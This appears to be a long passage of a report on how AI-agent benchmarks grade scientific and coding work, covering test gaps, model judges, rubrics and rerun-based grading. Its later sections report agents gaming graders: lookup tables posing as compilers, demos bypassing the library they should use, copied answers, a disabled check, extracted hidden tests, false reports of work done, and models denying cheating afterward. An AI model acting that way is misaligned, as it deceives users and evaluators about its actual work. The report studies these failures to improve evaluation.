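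A tester can check an invariant without knowing the right answer. *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenMM, which simulates the motion of molecules. For some types of simulation, OpenMM left out an energy correction needed for systems with a net electric charge. An agent calculated the energy of a single charged particle twice, using different values of a technical setting that should not affect the result, and the energies differed by about 1.3 kilojoules per mole. After the agent added the correction, the difference shrank to about 0.001, and a finer calculation reduced it to about 0.00002. The project's original tests did not include this comparison, so the error could have gone unnoticed.

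Another safeguard is to grade the steps of a calculation as well as its result. In *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), agents estimate how many decays of a hypothetical particle a detector would see, and the grader gives credit for each of the calculation's six stages. The physics also provides checks along the way. The particle's decay rates are proportional to the square of a coupling *g*, so doubling *g* must cut its average lifetime to a quarter and leave the proportions of its different decays unchanged.

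In a second set of tasks, the agents derive formulas. The grader tests whether a formula gives the right numbers and, separately, whether it is algebraically equivalent to the reference, since a correct formula can look quite different from the reference. The numerical test alone could pass a wrong formula that matches the reference at the few values tested.

### What experts found in scientific tests

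*AInsteinBench* contains 244 tasks from six scientific software projects. Many of the tasks come from merged pull requests, as in SWE-bench. Before release, experts in the relevant fields reviewed the tests. They added cases to tests that would pass a wrong fix and removed requirements for one particular implementation.

A patch for the chemistry toolkit RDKit shows why the first kind of review needs scientific knowledge. One RDKit function generates three-dimensional shapes for molecules and should fail if a shape is geometrically impossible. In many molecules, an atom's four neighbours sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. RDKit checks the volume of that tetrahedron, because a very flat one usually signals an impossible shape. But in real molecules with small fused rings, the tetrahedron around a ring atom can be unusually flat, and RDKit was rejecting some of these molecules.

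The maintainers relaxed the volume limit only for atoms in such rings. An agent instead lowered the limit for every molecule, from 0.50 to 0.20, and halved a related limit. The valid ring molecules now worked, but RDKit also generated shapes for molecules that cannot exist. The agent's patch still passed all the tests because they included many valid molecules but no impossible ones.

The second fault appeared in PySCF, a program for quantum chemistry. PySCF finds the state of a molecule's electrons by repeating a calculation until the answer stops changing. For an oxygen atom, the answer never settled when PySCF used a standard method for speeding this up. An agent changed how the method works, and the calculation then matched the reference energy to at least nine decimal places. It took about 16 rounds to get there, but the test allowed only nine rounds, so the test rejected the correct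 fix.

The bug report did not mention a limit on the number of rounds. Some limit is reasonable for a method meant to be fast, but nine rounds were simply enough for the maintainers' version. Duston and colleagues rightly call this a false rejection. They also acknowledge that tests remain an imperfect way to judge science, even after expert review.

Comparing numbers can work well when the grader runs the code and the task does not give away the answer. In another *AInsteinBench* task, an agent wrote code to set up a wormhole simulation. The code sums terms numbered from −*N* to *N*. The agent left out the term for zero, which should contribute 1, and forgot to make the negative terms positive. The largest value of one quantity came out as 2.26 instead of 80.18, and the test failed. Changing two lines fixed the result.

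Duston and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a lack of physics expertise. But the project's documentation prints the formula without the absolute value that makes the terms positive, so the agent may have copied one of the errors. In the ReviveBench fluid task, copying a printed formula was enough for full marks.

### Claims that agree with wrong results

A report can be consistent throughout and still be wrong. *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with 100 cases from 27 published articles. In each case, the agent receives a scientific question and the data, and must submit its code, numerical results, a figure and a list of claims. The grader runs the code and checks each part against the original analysis, allowing for approved alternative methods. It also checks whether the parts support one another.

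One case concerns how extreme heat affects the workload of food-delivery workers. The data give each estimate and the ends of its confidence interval on a logarithmic scale. The agent has to convert each value *x* to a percentage with the formula 100(e^*x* − 1). In the hottest conditions, orders per worker at lunchtime rise by 18.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.6% to 23.6%.

On the logarithmic scale, those three values are about 0.166, 0.119 and 0.212. An agent might convert the estimate but forget to convert the interval. Its results would then show 18.0 with an interval from 0.119 to 0.212, which does not contain the estimate. The agent could still write the correct sentence in its list of claims. A grader that checked only that sentence would pass it, although the submitted results and figure do not support it.

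Across ten complete runs of the benchmark, the agents' code ran successfully in 718 attempts, but the results were wrong in 49.3% of them. Liu, Nie and colleagues then compared how often the agent's claims and figures matched its own results when those results were right and when they were wrong. The last column of the table, calculated from their numbers, shows how much each check would help a grader that used only that check.

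| Check | Right results that pass | Wrong results that pass | Share wrong among accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The code runs | 100% | 100% | 49.3% |
| Claims match the agent's results | 91.8% | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| Figure matches the agent's results | 97.3% | 82.2% | 45.1% |

Checking the claims against the results is almost useless for finding wrong results, because the agents usually described their numbers accurately whether or not the numbers were right. Checking the figure helps a little, but nearly half of the accepted work would still be wrong.

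The benchmark's strictest score requires every claim to have full support from the data onward. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, ran successfully on all 100 cases but met this standard on only 18. The other 82 did not all have wrong results, because a faulty figure or an unsupported claim is also enough to fail.

Most of the 936 attempts that missed the strict standard failed early. 48.2% first went wrong when the agent selected or transformed the data, and another 30.1% failed because the code did not run or the submission was incomplete. A grader that checks only the final figure and claims does not examine these early steps.

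### Correct results that fail

Scientific graders also reject a lot of correct work. While building and checking ReviveBench, the researchers recorded 28 grader defects. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and only two, the fluid-dynamics fault and the 90% rule, accepted wrong work. The researchers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

Some graders set accuracy limits that the specified method could not meet. The researchers found four such limits by solving the test cases with the specified methods. In an accounting task, three models produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the reference because the reference included a scaling factor that the specification never defined. In a computer-aided design task, Opus 5 got 29 of 31 operations right at every level of reasoning effort. The two failures were due to grader defects, and its score rose to 31 once the researchers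 fixed them.

The 24 and the 2 are counts of defects, so neither *r* nor *f* can be calculated from them. The counts also depend on how people look for defects, because wrong work that passes rarely prompts an investigation, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Zhang and colleagues searched the graders of *Agents' Last Exam* for both kinds of fault and found the opposite pattern. Of the faults that survived their review, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made one too strict. One of the strict graders gives zero to standard commands for SLURM, a widely used job scheduler for computing clusters.

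False rejections can make an agent look worse than it is. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Its developers ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a fourth run 95% of the time. With three runs, the interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of their average. If all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width, so even a rounding difference would count as an error.

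In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hardest version of CORE-Bench with the benchmark's standard agent software and 78% with Claude Code. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who had supplied the Claude Code setup, pointed out grading errors in nine tasks. According to Aigazine, human review raised the score from 78% to 95%. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard page confirms that manual scoring corrected some grading errors. On 3 December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher behind the leaderboard, announced in a post on its *Insights* page that the benchmark was solved.

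Changing the agent software accounts for 36 points of the rise, and regrading accounts for 17. Only the regrading corrects the grader's mistakes. The 95% score is comparable only with scores that reviewers have corrected in the same way.

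## How model judges and rubrics pass flawed research

A script can check an agent's answer against a reference number, but many research questions have no such number. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new way of training a model works better than the usual one. It could choose among many datasets, comparisons and statistical tests, so two sound studies could have no code or numbers in common. A script written to check one would reject the other. Benchmarks of open-ended research therefore often use a model judge, which can read an unfamiliar submission and decide whether it meets a written criterion.

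### From a rubric to a score

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, had agents replicate 20 prominent machine-learning papers from the 2024 ICML conference. Each agent had to understand the paper, write its own code and run the experiments. The grading works roughly as follows:

1. The rubric's writers split the replication into parts, and split those parts again until each piece is a single requirement that a submission either meets or does not. They give every part a weight. In PaperBench, the original papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which contain 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper.
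2. The judge receives one requirement and evidence from the submission, such as code or a log, and marks the requirement as met or not met.
3. A program multiplies each mark by its weight and adds up the results.

If *sᵢ* is the mark for requirement *i* and *wᵢ* its weight, the score is

*R* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*, with Σ *wᵢ* = 1.

Weights multiply down the levels. If the experiments count for half the score and one experiment counts for a quarter of that half, that experiment is worth one eighth of the total.

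In the original tests, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. This score averages partial marks, so it does not mean the agent replicated a fifth of the papers.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the model o3-mini grades only the code. The grader doesn't run the code or check results, so a program that crashes halfway can get full marks if each piece looks right. A high Code-Dev score is evidence that an agent can write the code for a paper, but not that the code reproduces the paper's results.

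### What agreement with people leaves open

Starace and colleagues also tested the judge by comparing its marks with those of people who had graded a set of replication attempts against the same rubrics. The o3-mini judge reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that people also passed with the share of people's passes that the judge also passed.

F1 leaves out the requirements that both people and the judge marked as failed, so it does not determine *f*. If people pass 100 requirements, and the judge passes 83 of those plus 17 that people failed, F1 is 0.83. With the same F1, *f* is 17% if people failed 100 requirements in total and 50% if they failed only 34.

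The comparison also does not test the rubric itself. If no requirement covers a fatal flaw, the judge and the human graders will both miss it and still agree perfectly.

Checking a grader against human experts supports only the kind of judgment that was checked. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SurGE, a benchmark of machine-written literature surveys. Experts' rankings supported its scores for structure and content, but nobody had checked its citation scores against experts' judgments. The review also cites evidence that a judge can agree with experts about which systems are better while agreeing less about individual answers. Errors on individual answers can average out over a benchmark, so a judge that ranks agents well may still be unreliable on whether a particular result is sound.

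### Claims that the judge cannot check

A judge that sees only the report cannot check whether the agent ran the experiment as described. If the agent ran it once but reports an average over five runs, the judge cannot detect this from the text.

Outside reviewers also often lack the records they need to check a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The survey presents these rates as a rough guide. At least 11 of the 24 therefore released code without seeds or records, so a reviewer could read the program but not check what happened when it ran.

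A detailed report may still lack the information its readers need. SurveyBench, another benchmark that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe, rates the content of machine-written literature surveys, then has a model answer quiz questions using only passages from the survey. A system called DeepResearch got a higher content rating than a rival (4.42 against 4.20 out of 5) but a lower score on topic-specific questions (1.97 against 3.19 out of 10).

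Letting the judge open the agent's files helps. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave each of nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific agent service. Three model judges scored each of the 1,602 runs from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including scientific accuracy, communication and honesty. A score of 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The judges saw a digest of everything the agent did and could open the files it produced.

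With that access, the judges applied the label "overclaiming" in 31.4% of their assessments, but they often disagreed about which runs deserved it. At least one judge applied it to 54.4% of the runs, and all three applied it to only 12.9%. A benchmark with one judge would therefore miss many of the problems that another judge would report. Some of those reports may be false alarms, but K-Bench provides no way to tell how many because no person graded the runs.

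The judges rated communication at 7.33 on average and scientific accuracy at 6.22, and every model scored higher on communication. Ranking the nine models by communication gives the same order as ranking them by scientific accuracy, except that two weaker models swap places. Brueckner and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their conclusion that grading the prose alone would put the models in nearly the wrong order. Grading only the prose would mainly make all the models look better than they are. But the same judges gave both sets of marks, so good writing may have raised the accuracy scores as well.

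### How partial credit hides a failed result

A weighted score can be high even when the main result is wrong. In a hypothetical task, an agent must replicate a paper's finding that a new training method beats the standard one by five percentage points.

| Requirement | Weight | Submission A | Submission B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code implements the new method | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Code implements the standard method | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
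| Both run with the paper's settings | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Report includes a table, a chart and an explanation | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| New method wins by about five points | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **1.00** | **0.80** | **0.75** |

Submission A mixes up some of the data, so the new method does no better than the standard one. Submission B gets the right result but leaves it in a raw log. A scores higher, although only B replicates the finding. The judge grades every requirement correctly, so a more accurate judge would not help. The rubric's writers would have to give the central result more weight, or cap the score of any submission that misses it.

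*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce experiments from 93 published papers, mostly in physics, engineering and chemistry. One paper describes a set of eight antennas for a 5G phone. Its central claim is about matching, which is how little of the signal an antenna reflects back at its working frequency. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% on this task and Claude Opus 5 scored 41.3%, but neither reproduced the matching. They earned their marks on secondary properties such as gain and the isolation between antennas. GPT-6 Astra listed one critical length as a parameter but did not use it in the simulated antenna.

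Partial marks help show where an agent went wrong, and a score of 43.5% is clearly not a pass, but it can be misread as the share of the science reproduced. In PaperBenchX, the average score across all ten agent setups was 49.3%, but only 8.6% of attempts scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction.

A high threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it. The median PaperBenchX task has 38 requirements. If the requirements all had equal weight, a submission could fail three of them, including the central one, and still score 92%.

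### The same answer, a different verdict

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their *Veritas* audit, using 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to find information. One model judge grades all the tasks by checking each answer against a list of factual claims. The researchers gave it answers whose correct verdicts they already knew.

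| Answer given to the judge | Correct behaviour | Tasks where the judge erred |
|---|---|---:|
| The reference claims, word for word | Accept every claim | 25 |
| The same input twice | Give the same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | Accept | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Reject | 40 |

The judge changed its verdict between runs on 14.4% of the tasks, even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model chooses its words least randomly. Anyone who runs such a judge only once per answer will not see these changes.

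The last two tests cover the judge's instruction to allow numbers to be off by up to 5%. A single line of code can apply that rule without error, but the judge accepted numbers outside the limit on 40 tasks and rejected numbers within it on 100. If all 500 tasks contain numbers, *f* is 8% for deviations over the limit and *r* is 20% for deviations within it. If some tasks contain no numbers, both rates are higher.

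This judge therefore failed correct answers more often than it passed wrong ones. These tasks are also easier to grade than research because they have definite answers. A requirement such as "the experiments support the conclusion" leaves the judge much more to decide, and its verdicts on such requirements are probably no more consistent.

Scores can change more when a different judge grades the work than when the same judge grades it twice. In K-Bench, the strictest of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 22.2% of the runs fully successful, while the most lenient, Qwen3.8-Max, rated 48.9% fully successful. Their scores were furthest apart on scientific accuracy and closest on communication. Yet the three judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. K-Bench is therefore decent evidence of which of two models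 is better when the gap between them is large, but poor evidence of how much of either model's work is acceptable.

The judges disagreed, however, about first place. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the nine models under test, ranked itself first, while the other two judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Opus 5 an average of 6.40, and the other two gave it 8.15 and 8.29. After allowing for GPT-5.6 Sol's general strictness, Brueckner and colleagues estimate that it favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place. They had hidden the models' names, so it may have recognised its own style or given higher scores to work done the way it would do it.

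A majority vote among the three judges would not settle such disputes. On 335 runs, two judges accepted the work and one rejected it, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the one rejecting it in 311 of them. The vote would therefore mostly match the verdicts of the two more lenient judges. Without a set of runs graded by scientists, nobody can tell whether those two or GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to the truth.

### Two papers that the original researchers rejected

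Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used expert reviewers instead of a model judge. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power and web access for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

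The agents did all the engineering without human help. The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

A check that the code runs and that its output matches the numbers in the paper would have missed the reviewers' main objections. They found that the agents had no good reason for their choice of data and experiments, and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents started with ideas close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. They found no effect and presented this as a discovery, even though an experiment that small can miss a real effect.

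Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to have other AI tools review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. This shows that models can spot serious flaws in research, at least when asked for a critical review. It does not show that they can tell good papers from bad ones, because the agents gave them no good papers to review, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record.

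Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent whose papers deserved acceptance half the time would still have two out of two rejected a quarter of the time. The very low scores are stronger evidence than the rejections, since neither paper was near the borderline. Another attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, went wrong in similar ways, so the evidence covers a second agent but still only two questions.

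The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind review can be inconsistent too. In both 2014 and 2021, two NeurIPS committees assessed the same submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews, along with the agent's work on the question whose original paper is now public, so other experts can check at least one of the rejections.

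### Rerunning the work before grading it

PaperBenchX tries to deal with unsupported claims by grading only what the evaluators can produce again. The agent submits its code with one command that runs the whole experiment. The grading then has four steps:

1. The evaluators delete every result the agent produced and restore only its submitted files in a fresh copy of the environment.
2. They run the command with the network switched off and the grading files out of reach.
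3. They freeze the new output, including the simulator's logs and raw data, so that nothing can change it.
4. Fixed programs check units, formats and numerical limits, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the requirements that need scientific knowledge. The agent's report may point to evidence but cannot replace it.

This stops several of the failures described above. An agent gets no credit for a result it describes but never produced, or for an old file that its code cannot recreate. Programs check the numerical limits, which the MCP-Atlas judge often got wrong.

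A rerun would not reveal that an agent had written the published number into its code, because the same number would come out each time. Agents can see the values in the paper, so PaperBenchX also requires logs and raw data from the simulator. Someone still has to decide whether the agent ran the right simulation. The fluid program with no computational grid would also have given the same output on every rerun.

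One PaperBenchX task concerns a component that passes light into an optical chip. GPT-6 Astra's submission ran completely and got full marks for execution, but only 41.9% for validation, which covers whether the results support the paper's claim. Its simulation gave a coupling of only 0.0474 for one polarisation of the light. Kimi K3 got the highest marks for its model of the component, but part of its output was "not a number", the value software returns when a calculation has no valid numerical result.

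In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both building the scientific model and running it, but only 53 of those attempts counted as full reproductions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe a similar gap in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, where one agent's programs ran properly 92.2% of the time but succeeded at the task only 32.4% of the time.

PaperBenchX's rubric caught these errors, so its grading does more than confirm that code runs. But its verdicts on validity still depend partly on a model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which favoured its own work in K-Bench. In PaperBenchX, Sol graded its own submissions and those of GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same company. Astra leads with 59.1%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 58.2%, and fully reproduced 13 papers to Fable's 12. Even a slight bias in Astra's favour could account for a lead that small.

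Wu and colleagues tested each rubric on successful, incomplete and invalid work before release and had two outside experts review it, but they do not report how often the judge agreed with experts on the agents' actual submissions. That comparison matters most for faults like those Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers found. Rerunning those two agents' experiments would probably have produced the same small datasets and null results, with no errors in the logs.

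## Accidental passes and deliberate exploitation

An agent can get an undeserved pass in three ways. It may attempt the whole task and make an unintentional error that the grader misses. It may build only what the grader checks. Or it may bypass the task by copying an answer or interfering with the grading.

The distinction matters because honest errors should become rarer as models improve, whereas an agent that aims only to satisfy the grader may get better at doing so.

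### Three passes on one task

In an invented task, agents must write a `median` function for lists of any length. The grader tries only `[3, 1, 2]` and `[9, 7, 1, 3, 5]`, and three agents pass.

Agent A tries to handle every list but forgets that a list of even length has two middle entries to average, so it submits `sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]`. Agent B can see the tests, notices that both test lists have odd lengths, and submits the same line because that is enough to pass. Agent C finds the reference solution in a leftover file and copies it.

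| Evidence | Agent A: honest error | Agent B: only what is checked | Agent C: copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdict | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Held-out test on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Inspection of the code | No case for even lengths | No case for even lengths | Correct |
| Log of the run | No sign that A noticed the gap | B notes that the tests use only odd lengths | C opens the answer file |

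Held-out tests, which an agent cannot see while it works, show that the function A and B wrote is faulty. They can't show why each agent wrote it, because the code is identical. Only the log, which records an agent's actions and written reasoning, can distinguish the two agents, and only if B wrote down its reason.

C's function is correct, so it will pass any correct test. A user would be happy with it, but the pass is not evidence that C can write a median function. If C had instead altered the tests to accept a broken function, that function would fail the original tests.

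Intent is therefore harder to establish than error, and ReviveBench's researchers inferred none from the fluid program that never simulated a fluid.

### A demo in place of a library

Ma and colleagues studied what happens when agents can run the grader while they work. They gave agents a working data table for web pages, built in the React framework, and asked them to rebuild it in another framework, Angular. The agents had to deliver it as a library that other programmers could reuse.

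The grader had 222 tests of the table's behaviour in a browser. A library does nothing until a program uses it, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. GitHub's Copilot agent did the task three times with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5 in each of three conditions:

- **No tests.** The agent checked its work in its own way, and the researchers ran the tests afterwards.
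- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests and see the name and result of each one, but not its code. The instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal.
- **Tests without the warning.** The agent had the same access, with looser instructions.

| Condition | Scores out of 222 | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| No tests | 148–189 | 0 of 6 |
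| Tests with a warning | 161–222 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests without the warning | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

The score of 161 came from an agent that had the tests but never ran them. The other 11 agents with access to the tests scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those runs the demo had its own code for features such as sorting or selecting rows, and the library's version was either missing or never used. One GPT-5.5 agent put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, and reported that it had delivered the standalone components.

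More tests of the table's behaviour would not have caught this, because the demo behaved correctly. The researchers had to inspect the code and then disable parts of the library. Disabling an unused part changed no test result, as described earlier. When they disabled the resizing code in a Claude library that its demo did use, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed.

Ma and colleagues say that the agents were not cheating, since the tests were fair and the test code was hidden. They leave open whether the agents knew that they were falling short. At least one agent had planned to fall short. Its log contains the aim to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

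This evidence comes from 18 runs on one task, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is. The zero in the first row is also partly due to the study's design. Those agents delivered no demo, so the researchers wrote demos that used the libraries, which made a bypass impossible. Part of a library could still have been missing, but none was. Access to the tests also helped somewhat, since four of the Claude runs scored 222 with a working library.

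### The gap between visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between agents' results on visible and held-out tests across 30 larger tasks. In each task, an agent builds a whole program from a written specification. The programs range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

The agent can run a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature each. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The gap is

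Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out),

where *s* is the share of tests the program passes. A reference solution passes both sets, so a gap of zero is possible.

One of the tasks is to build a compiler, which translates programs written in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Three programs had these results:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
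| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The lookup table came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" recognises a test program and produces the stored output. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the software that managed the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Choosing submissions by test score alone can therefore favour an exploit over a real solution from the same agent.

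Claude's C Compiler is a separate project that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision. Its main fault is that it accepts invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Its developers had tested it on a public set of valid programs, so their tests could not reveal this fault. Its 83.3% score on the 299 held-out tests is also inflated, because 150 of them come from that same public set. If it passes all 150, it passes only about 66% of the rest.

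Honest errors contribute to the gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they call it a measure of "reward hacking", which means raising a score without achieving the goal behind it. Tests that combine features are harder, and even a careful programmer could fail some of them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its features did not share information about tables and columns. The researchers do not consider this deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare when they inspected and sorted the programs.

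The gap is still good evidence of how far visible tests can overstate a program's quality. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, but the fit is weak (*R*² = 0.21), so size does not reliably predict the gap on a single task.

Giving the agent some tests that combine features reduced the average gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

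### Leaked answers and fooled graders

Held-out tests work less well against agents that bypass the task. CAISI, the part of the US standards institute NIST that evaluates AI models, used a language model to search its records of past runs for two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the grading program without doing the intended task. People confirmed each successful case.

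In Cybench, agents solve hacking puzzles from past competitions by finding a secret string. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle using an answer or walkthrough from the web, and one case in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents had internet access so that they could install the software each task needed, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

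GPT-4o gamed the grader on a task in CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a known security flaw. It was supposed to send a request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but it flooded the server with random data instead. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the attack passed. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that clearly did not solve the issue. In one, it disabled a failing check instead of fixing the cause.

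Those five cases would make up 2% of o4-mini's passes on SWE-bench even if it passed only half the tasks, while Wang and colleagues found that at least 7.8% of other agents' passing patches were wrong. The models differ, and CAISI's search may have missed cases, but the comparison suggests that most wrong passes on SWE-bench are accidental. Agents cannot see the benchmark's grading tests, which makes it hard to build only what the tests check.

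CAISI saw many more attempted exploits than successful ones. Several models edited SWE-bench's test files, for example, but the grader restores those files before it runs them. Some benchmarks have been far less secure and have given full scores to programs that solved nothing.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks. They searched 1,634 of these runs, on three benchmarks, in detail for shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent found the reference answer, either in a copy of the benchmark on the hosting site Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

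The logs also revealed a leak that no agent had sought. The official software for τ-bench included an agent whose prompt contained examples from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

An agent's own account is weaker evidence than a record of its actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models 475 times each on hacking tasks, then asked them about their conduct. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning for the step in question. Others considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

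### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a headline measurement almost meaningless. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR runs a model six times on each task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

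METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
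|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. It also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol does the job within the rules, but it may understate Sol's skill, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Leaving the runs out would bias the result if Sol cheated more on harder tasks, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most here. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so the 270-hour figure probably reflects cheating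 more than skill.

### Whether better models will close the gap

Undeserved passes might disappear as models improve, even if the graders stay the same, because better models make fewer honest errors. SpecBench offers some support for this. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test scores, although even the strongest had some gap. Almost all the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so the improvement appeared only in the held-out results. ReviveBench's fluid task fits the same pattern, since the three strongest models wrote real solvers.

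A more skilled agent also has more ways to pass a check without doing the task. For example, an agent that can write a compiler can also work out that a lookup table will score higher. In CAISI's records, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models, solved Cybench puzzles with answers from the web. There were only four such cases, but finding a usable answer online takes some ability.

Whether an agent uses such a shortcut seems to depend more on its training than on its skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's cheating rates, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating. The rates include guessing and attacks on unrelated systems, so they do not measure how many passes were undeserved. AISI also treats them as minimums because its monitor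 may have missed some cases.

Two other organisations found much wider differences. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. For a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 25 of its own scenarios, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both tests put Grok and Gemini models far above Opus 5.5, though their percentages are not comparable. Differences this large among recent models are hard to explain by skill alone.

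The claim that better models will close the gap is therefore reasonable for honest errors but weak for exploitation. Developers can apparently train models to cheat less, but that is separate from making them more capable. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work sometimes helps. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the libraries stayed intact in all three Claude runs with the warning, but two of the three GPT-5.5 agents still bypassed theirs.

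A low cheating rate can also be misleading. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

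## What false acceptance does to scores, rankings and trends

A wrong artifact that passes raises an agent's score, and a correct one that fails lowers it. Anyone who knows the two error rates, *f* and *r*, can calculate how far a score is from the agent's true success rate.

### From success rate to score

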